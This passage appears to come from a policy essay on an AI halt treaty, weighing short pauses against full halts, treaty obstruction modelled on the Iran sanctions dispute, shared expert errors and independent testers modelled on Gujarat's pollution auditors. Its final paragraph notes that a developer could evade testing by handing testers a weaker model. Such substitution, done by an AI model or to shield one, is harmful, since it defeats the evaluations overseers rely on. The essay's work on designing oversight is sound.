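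The best answer is probably to limit the harm from false alarms by using a short pause. If 30% of passing scores were mistaken, developers would lose an average of about 110 days per pass to needless year-long halts, compared with 18 days for 60-day pauses. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some company safety policies also require action before a system reaches the dangerous ability. Acting early makes a missed halt less likely but adds false alarms, so it suits a short pause better than a full halt.

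Default halts are prone to obstruction, as has happened with the Iran sanctions since they returned. China and Russia maintain that the sanctions expired permanently in October 2025. By June 2026 they had opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the panel of experts, and the dispute had left the sanctions committee without a chair, according to the Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, with 11 members voting in favour and two abstaining, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

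The sanctions returned by default, but the committee worked by consensus and the panel needed a new vote to continue. A halt treaty should therefore keep its inspectors, their budget and their powers in place until the parties vote to end them. It could also provide for a stand-in when governments cannot agree on an appointment. These provisions would not force a powerful state to let the inspectors in.

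Independent experts can also share a mistake. If nearly all of them believe that general intelligence requires a body, disclosing their finances will not reveal the mistake, and there may be no dissent to publish. Governments could appoint people from several fields and pay a second team to assess the same system with its own methods. A disagreement between the teams could extend the pause for a limited time. This would cost more, and two teams trained in the same research community might still make the same error.

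Experts who depend on laboratories for access have a reason to avoid offending them. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests a partial remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for some factories to receive randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

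A halt treaty could assign and pay its testers the way Gujarat did its auditors. If a developer refused access, the treaty could count its model as having passed the test, which would trigger the halt. But testing AI would be harder than auditing in Gujarat, where auditors could measure what came out of a chimney. A developer could give testers a weaker version of its model, and they would need access to its computers and training records to detect the substitution.
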